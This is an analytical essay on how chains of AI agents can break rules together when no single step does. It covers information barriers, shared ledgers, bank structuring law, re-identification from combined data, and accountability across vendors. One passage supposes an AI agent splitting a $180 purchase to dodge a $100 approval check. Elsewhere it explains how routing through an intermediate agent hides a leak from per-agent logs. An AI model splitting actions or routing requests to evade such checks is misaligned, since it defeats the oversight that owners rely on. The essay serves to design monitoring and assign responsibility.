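A bank that advises companies on mergers often learns about a deal before the public does. Its traders could profit from that knowledge, so banks set up information barriers, rules that keep the advisory side's secrets from the trading side. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution with an AI agent on each side. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal, as its job requires, and then delegates a task to the trading agent, which does it within its own permissions and sends back an answer. The advisory agent now holds information from both sides of the barrier, although neither agent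 broke a rule that applied to it alone.

The request can also leak information. Suppose the advisory agent asks how quickly someone could buy 5% of a certain company's shares. A trader who reads the request can guess that the company is a takeover target, even though the agent has copied nothing from the deal file.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a ledger shared by all the company's agents. It records which side of a barrier each agent has read from, the highest sensitivity level of the data, and which agent delegated to which. If an agent that has read deal data proposes an action involving the trading side, the policy returns 1, and the policy engine can block the request before it goes out.

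In their own example, a check could probably apply this policy using only one agent's log, although they argue that none could. The advisory agent's log contains both the deal data and the request, so a monitor that knew which side the recipient works on could block the request. The shared record becomes essential when a third agent comes between the advisory and trading agents. Suppose the advisory agent asks a research agent for a market report, and the research agent asks the trading agent for figures. The advisory agent's log then shows no contact with the trading side, and the research agent's log shows no deal file, so the company needs a record that follows the delegations to connect them.

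If the research agent opens the deal file and reports what it found, the advisory agent learns about the deal without opening the file itself. Kaptein and colleagues say that, at a minimum, the sensitivity level and barrier tags from a delegated task should carry over to the agent that delegated it.

A company also has to decide how long a tag lasts. The ledger in the paper covers active tasks, but an agent with long-term memory could read the deal file on Monday and contact the trading side in a new session on Tuesday. The tag should therefore last at least as long as the agent can remember the data. The engine that Kaptein's company is developing may also miss a violation when many agents act at once, because updates take a moment to reach every agent. Making every agent wait for the latest entry would fix this but slow them down.

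### Cash deposits under $10,000

US banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A customer with $14,000 could try to avoid the report by making two deposits of $7,000.

A running total catches the simplest version of this. *Aggregation*, a section of the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must combine transactions from all its US branches and count weekend deposits towards the next business day.

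FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) applies the rule to a money transfer company. A customer hands $7,000 in cash to each of two outlets on the same day. Neither outlet knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both, so it has to file the report, whether the customer sends the money to one recipient or two. The outlets are much like two purchasing agents with separate logs and a shared budget.

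The total resets every day, though. *Appendix A to Part 103* (1988), a collection of Treasury rulings, describes a customer who bought $9,000 to $9,900 of cashier's checks with cash at a bank each day, trying to use a different teller each time. At $9,500 a day, such a customer could convert $47,500 in a working week without the bank filing a cash report.

The offence of structuring is therefore much broader than the reporting rule. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, defines it as conducting cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, to evade the reporting requirement. The daily total need not exceed $10,000 at any bank. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another US law or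 the transactions are part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Intent turns a series of ordinary deposits into a crime, and Congress and the courts have disagreed about how much intent to require. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, some appeals courts did not consider structuring a crime before Congress passed a law specifically against it in 1986. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to prove that defendants knew structuring was illegal, partly because it considered structuring "not inevitably nefarious". Congress removed that requirement later that year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to avoid the report.

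A bank usually can't tell from the transactions alone whether a customer is splitting up deposits to avoid a report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,900 in takings on Monday and again on Wednesday leaves the same record as someone who splits $19,800 to avoid the report. By the pair test, no monitor that receives only the amounts and dates can distinguish them. FFIEC tells examiners not to assume that two such deposits are structuring, and to look first at the customer's history and the nature of the transactions.

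A company that supervises its own agents has an easier task, because it can limit the total whatever the reason for the purchases. Intent matters more when the company decides what to do after a breach. Three orders of $90 may be a coincidence, but an agent that splits a $180 order after learning that anything above $100 needs approval will probably find ways around other limits too. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan around the rules this way, and they call that assumption fragile.

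### What bank monitoring finds

Public figures on bank monitoring mostly measure how often investigators use the reports, not the false alarm rate. In a letter summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), members of Congress put the 2025 totals at about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. They also cited a 2024 finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the cash reports.

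An unread cash report isn't a false alarm, since the customer did handle more than $10,000. But that threshold hasn't changed since 1972. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, calculates that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. The adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

The closest thing to a false alarm rate comes from an audit of the structuring investigations run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA) announced the results in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that the money was legal in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which the auditors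 could determine its source. Some of these people may still have broken the law, because structuring is an offence even with legally earned money. But the IRS's own procedures described the purpose of its seizures as disrupting criminal enterprises, and by that standard about nine in ten of these cases had the wrong target. Investigators had also chosen to pursue these cases, so they were not unreviewed alerts.

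However, in almost 89% of the IRS's criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025, the main subject was associated with at least one bank report or similar filing. This doesn't show that the filing helped, and people who handle a lot of cash will often have one anyway. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a filing. The filings therefore seem more useful for investigating existing suspects than for finding new ones. The same may be true of agents' logs, which would be a reason to keep some records for investigations without raising an alarm about every pattern in them.

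### Harmless facts that identify a person

Several facts can also identify a person when combined, even if none of them does alone. Suppose a clinic's agent gives an outside researcher a table of patients' diagnoses, with row numbers instead of names. In later sessions the researcher asks for the patients' postcodes, then their sex, then their dates of birth. Each request passes a filter that blocks names and social security numbers. But anyone who has this data and a list of names with the same three facts, such as a voter register, may now be able to identify the patients.

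Many people share any given date of birth, sex or postcode. If birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 29,200 possible dates of birth, and more than 11,000 Americans share each one. A US postcode (ZIP code) may cover 10,000 people. But date of birth and sex together have 58,400 possible combinations, far more than the number of residents, so about 84% of residents would be the only person in the postcode with their combination. In a postcode with 30,000 people, about 60% would be.

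The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000, using 1990 census data, that these three facts could single out 87% of the US population. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. By either estimate, most Americans could be identified from three facts that a content filter would probably allow.

A check with memory could list the fields that each recipient has already received and refuse to release the one that would complete the set. But the risk also depends on what the recipient knows from elsewhere, and the clinic has no record of that. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever else the recipient knows, but it works for noisy statistics and not for a table of individual patients.

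An agent with a long memory can make such combinations by itself. Stewart points out that it may use remarks from separate conversations to infer things about someone's health or political views that the person never disclosed. Deleting one remark doesn't help if the agent can reconstruct it from the others. Stewart proposes that deleting a fact should also remove every inference based on it, and that the agent should be unable to work the fact out again, but rates the feasibility of the second requirement as low.

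### Joining the records

Before a bank can add up one person's deposits, it has to know which accounts to include. FinCEN considered a man who was the main owner of several businesses and had signing authority over all their accounts. Common ownership alone doesn't require the bank to add the businesses' cash together; that depends on all the facts. In FinCEN guidance on an earlier ruling, one relevant fact was that an owner of three companies regularly used money from one to pay the expenses of the others, which matching names would not reveal.

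Mistakes in linking accounts to people cause both false reports and missed ones. If a bank wrongly merges two customers called John Smith who each deposit $6,000, it reports a $12,000 total that neither of them reached. If it fails to notice that one John Smith has two accounts, it misses a total it should have reported. A company that provides AI agents has the same problem when one person opens five accounts or five colleagues share one account.

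Investigators also get less help than they could in identifying a company's owners. According to the GAO, a March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the entities that previously had to report their owners to FinCEN. GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) describes an August 2026 final rule that keeps this exemption with limited changes.

Sometimes no single company has all the records. A customer who deposits $7,000 at each of two unrelated banks may be guilty of structuring, but neither bank has a total to report. Kaptein and colleagues designed their shared ledger for one organisation, and they say extending it to several raises unsolved questions about trust, liability and information sharing. Stewart gives the example of a hiring agent that delegates screening, skills assessment and interview scoring to three other agents with separate records. Nobody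 can measure the whole process unless all three provide compatible records, and Stewart says current systems don't do this.

Companies could exchange totals or tags instead of full logs, but even a tag can be sensitive. If a shared ledger shows that an advisory agent has opened a deal file about a company, anyone who can read the ledger knows that a deal may be coming.

Full logs are worse because they contain the data that the rules protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two levels of record. Auditors could routinely see which policies the engine applied and what it decided, while only people investigating an incident could see the text of each step. Those restrictions have to work in practice. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN, which receives roughly 88,000 records a day, fell short on several data protection requirements.

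### The case against collecting more

There are good reasons not to collect more data to close these gaps. The Cato Institute (2026), which campaigns against bank reporting, argues that banks file the vast majority of their reports because someone used a lot of cash, not because anyone suspected a crime. More monitoring means more alarms about innocent people, and a breach of the stored records would expose more. Pooling records also makes it easier to re-identify people, so a system built to catch one composition failure can make another more likely.

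US policy has recently moved towards collecting less transaction data. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering raising reporting thresholds and may take account of how long a bank has known a customer. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would raise the $10,000 reporting threshold to $30,000. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that in November 2026 regulators dropped a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250.

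The pair test can help a company decide how little information to keep. If a rule never treats two histories differently, the record for that rule doesn't need to distinguish them. The company can delete the running total for a daily spending limit at midnight. An information barrier needs only a tag, not the contents of the deal file. But such small records are useless for investigating a harm that nobody foresaw. A company that handles dangerous or very valuable things may reasonably keep full logs for a few months, under tight control, while one that buys stationery has little reason to.

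### Who answers when every part worked

In a composition failure, no step breaks its own rule, so nobody can be held responsible for building or running a step that did. Stewart uses the term "delegation laundering" for chains of agents in which responsibility disappears because no single component made the decision. Investigators may not find a step to blame either. In the insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, only the order in which the steps ran determined which one brought the count below the limit.

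*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines the same problem in hiring software. An employer may buy a program that extracts facts from résumés from one vendor and a ranking program from another, then set its own cutoff score. The first vendor ignores applicants' race and sex, the second aims for equal selection rates, and the employer's cutoff meets the four-fifths rule. All three can claim to meet some standard of fairness, even if the combined system discriminates.

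Repairing such a system can be as hard as assigning blame. The employer may be legally responsible but unable to change the vendor's model, and the vendor can't change the employer's cutoff. By the time someone complains, the vendor may have replaced the version that made the decision, and the employer may have no record of the cutoff it used.

Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research and laws and did not test any software. An employer can test the complete process with matched résumés without looking inside any of the programs, so they claim more than they need to when they say that nobody could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. With the vendors' help, the employer can also replace one program at a time to see which replacement removes the difference in results. But if replacing either program removes it, the test can't show which vendor should pay, so somebody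 has to assign responsibility before the harm occurs.

The simplest choice is to hold the deployer responsible, meaning the company that uses the system. New York City's hiring law does this. It places duties on employers but none on vendors, who can cite trade secrets to decline to take part in an audit. Rejected applicants then know whom to approach, and the employer can always stop using the software. But the employer may be unable to find the fault, and it may not meet its legal duties. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required audit reports. A deployer may also pass the blame down to the employee who clicked "approve". Stewart cites the scholar Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people blamed for a system they had little control over.

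Responsibility could also fall on whoever designed the workflow, because they decided which checks to include and in what order. In the purchasing and insurance examples, the designer could have prevented the failure with one more check. When an agent chooses its own steps, the designer can't foresee every sequence, but still decides which tools the agent has and which totals the system tracks. The designer may not know how customers will use the system, though. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that hiring software trained on one company's data can become biased at another company with different applicants. By their account, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law therefore give duties to both the supplier and the deployer.

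Responsibility can also be assigned at each hand-off. Stewart proposes that companies declare in advance which agents may delegate to which, name someone responsible at each boundary, limit the length of the delegation chain and log every delegation. This makes it much easier to trace what happened. But if each party promises only that its own part is acceptable, all of them can keep their promises and the overall result can still be unacceptable, as in the hiring process that met the 80% standard at each of its three stages but not overall.

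The promise could instead cover everything up to that point. If each stage of that hiring process used a different vendor's tool, the second vendor would be in breach even though its tool is no less fair than the first. It would not have been in breach if the employer had run the tools in the opposite order. A contract can avoid this by dividing the cost of such a failure between the vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that also settle who has to fix what, and how quickly.

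The deployer seems the best choice to answer to the people harmed, since those people have no contract with anyone else in the chain and can't be expected to work out who in it was at fault. The deployer can then recover some of the cost from the designer or the vendors, using the hand-off records as evidence. This requires that the deployer be able to secure a right to those records and to a repair when it buys the software.

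The ruling on the money transfer company suggests another principle, that the duty should fall on whoever knows about all the parts. The company could have added up the two payments of $7,000, but neither outlet could. On its own, though, this principle rewards ignorance, because a company that never combines its agents' logs never learns that they have broken a rule together. So a regulator or customer who relies on it should also require the company to track the total.
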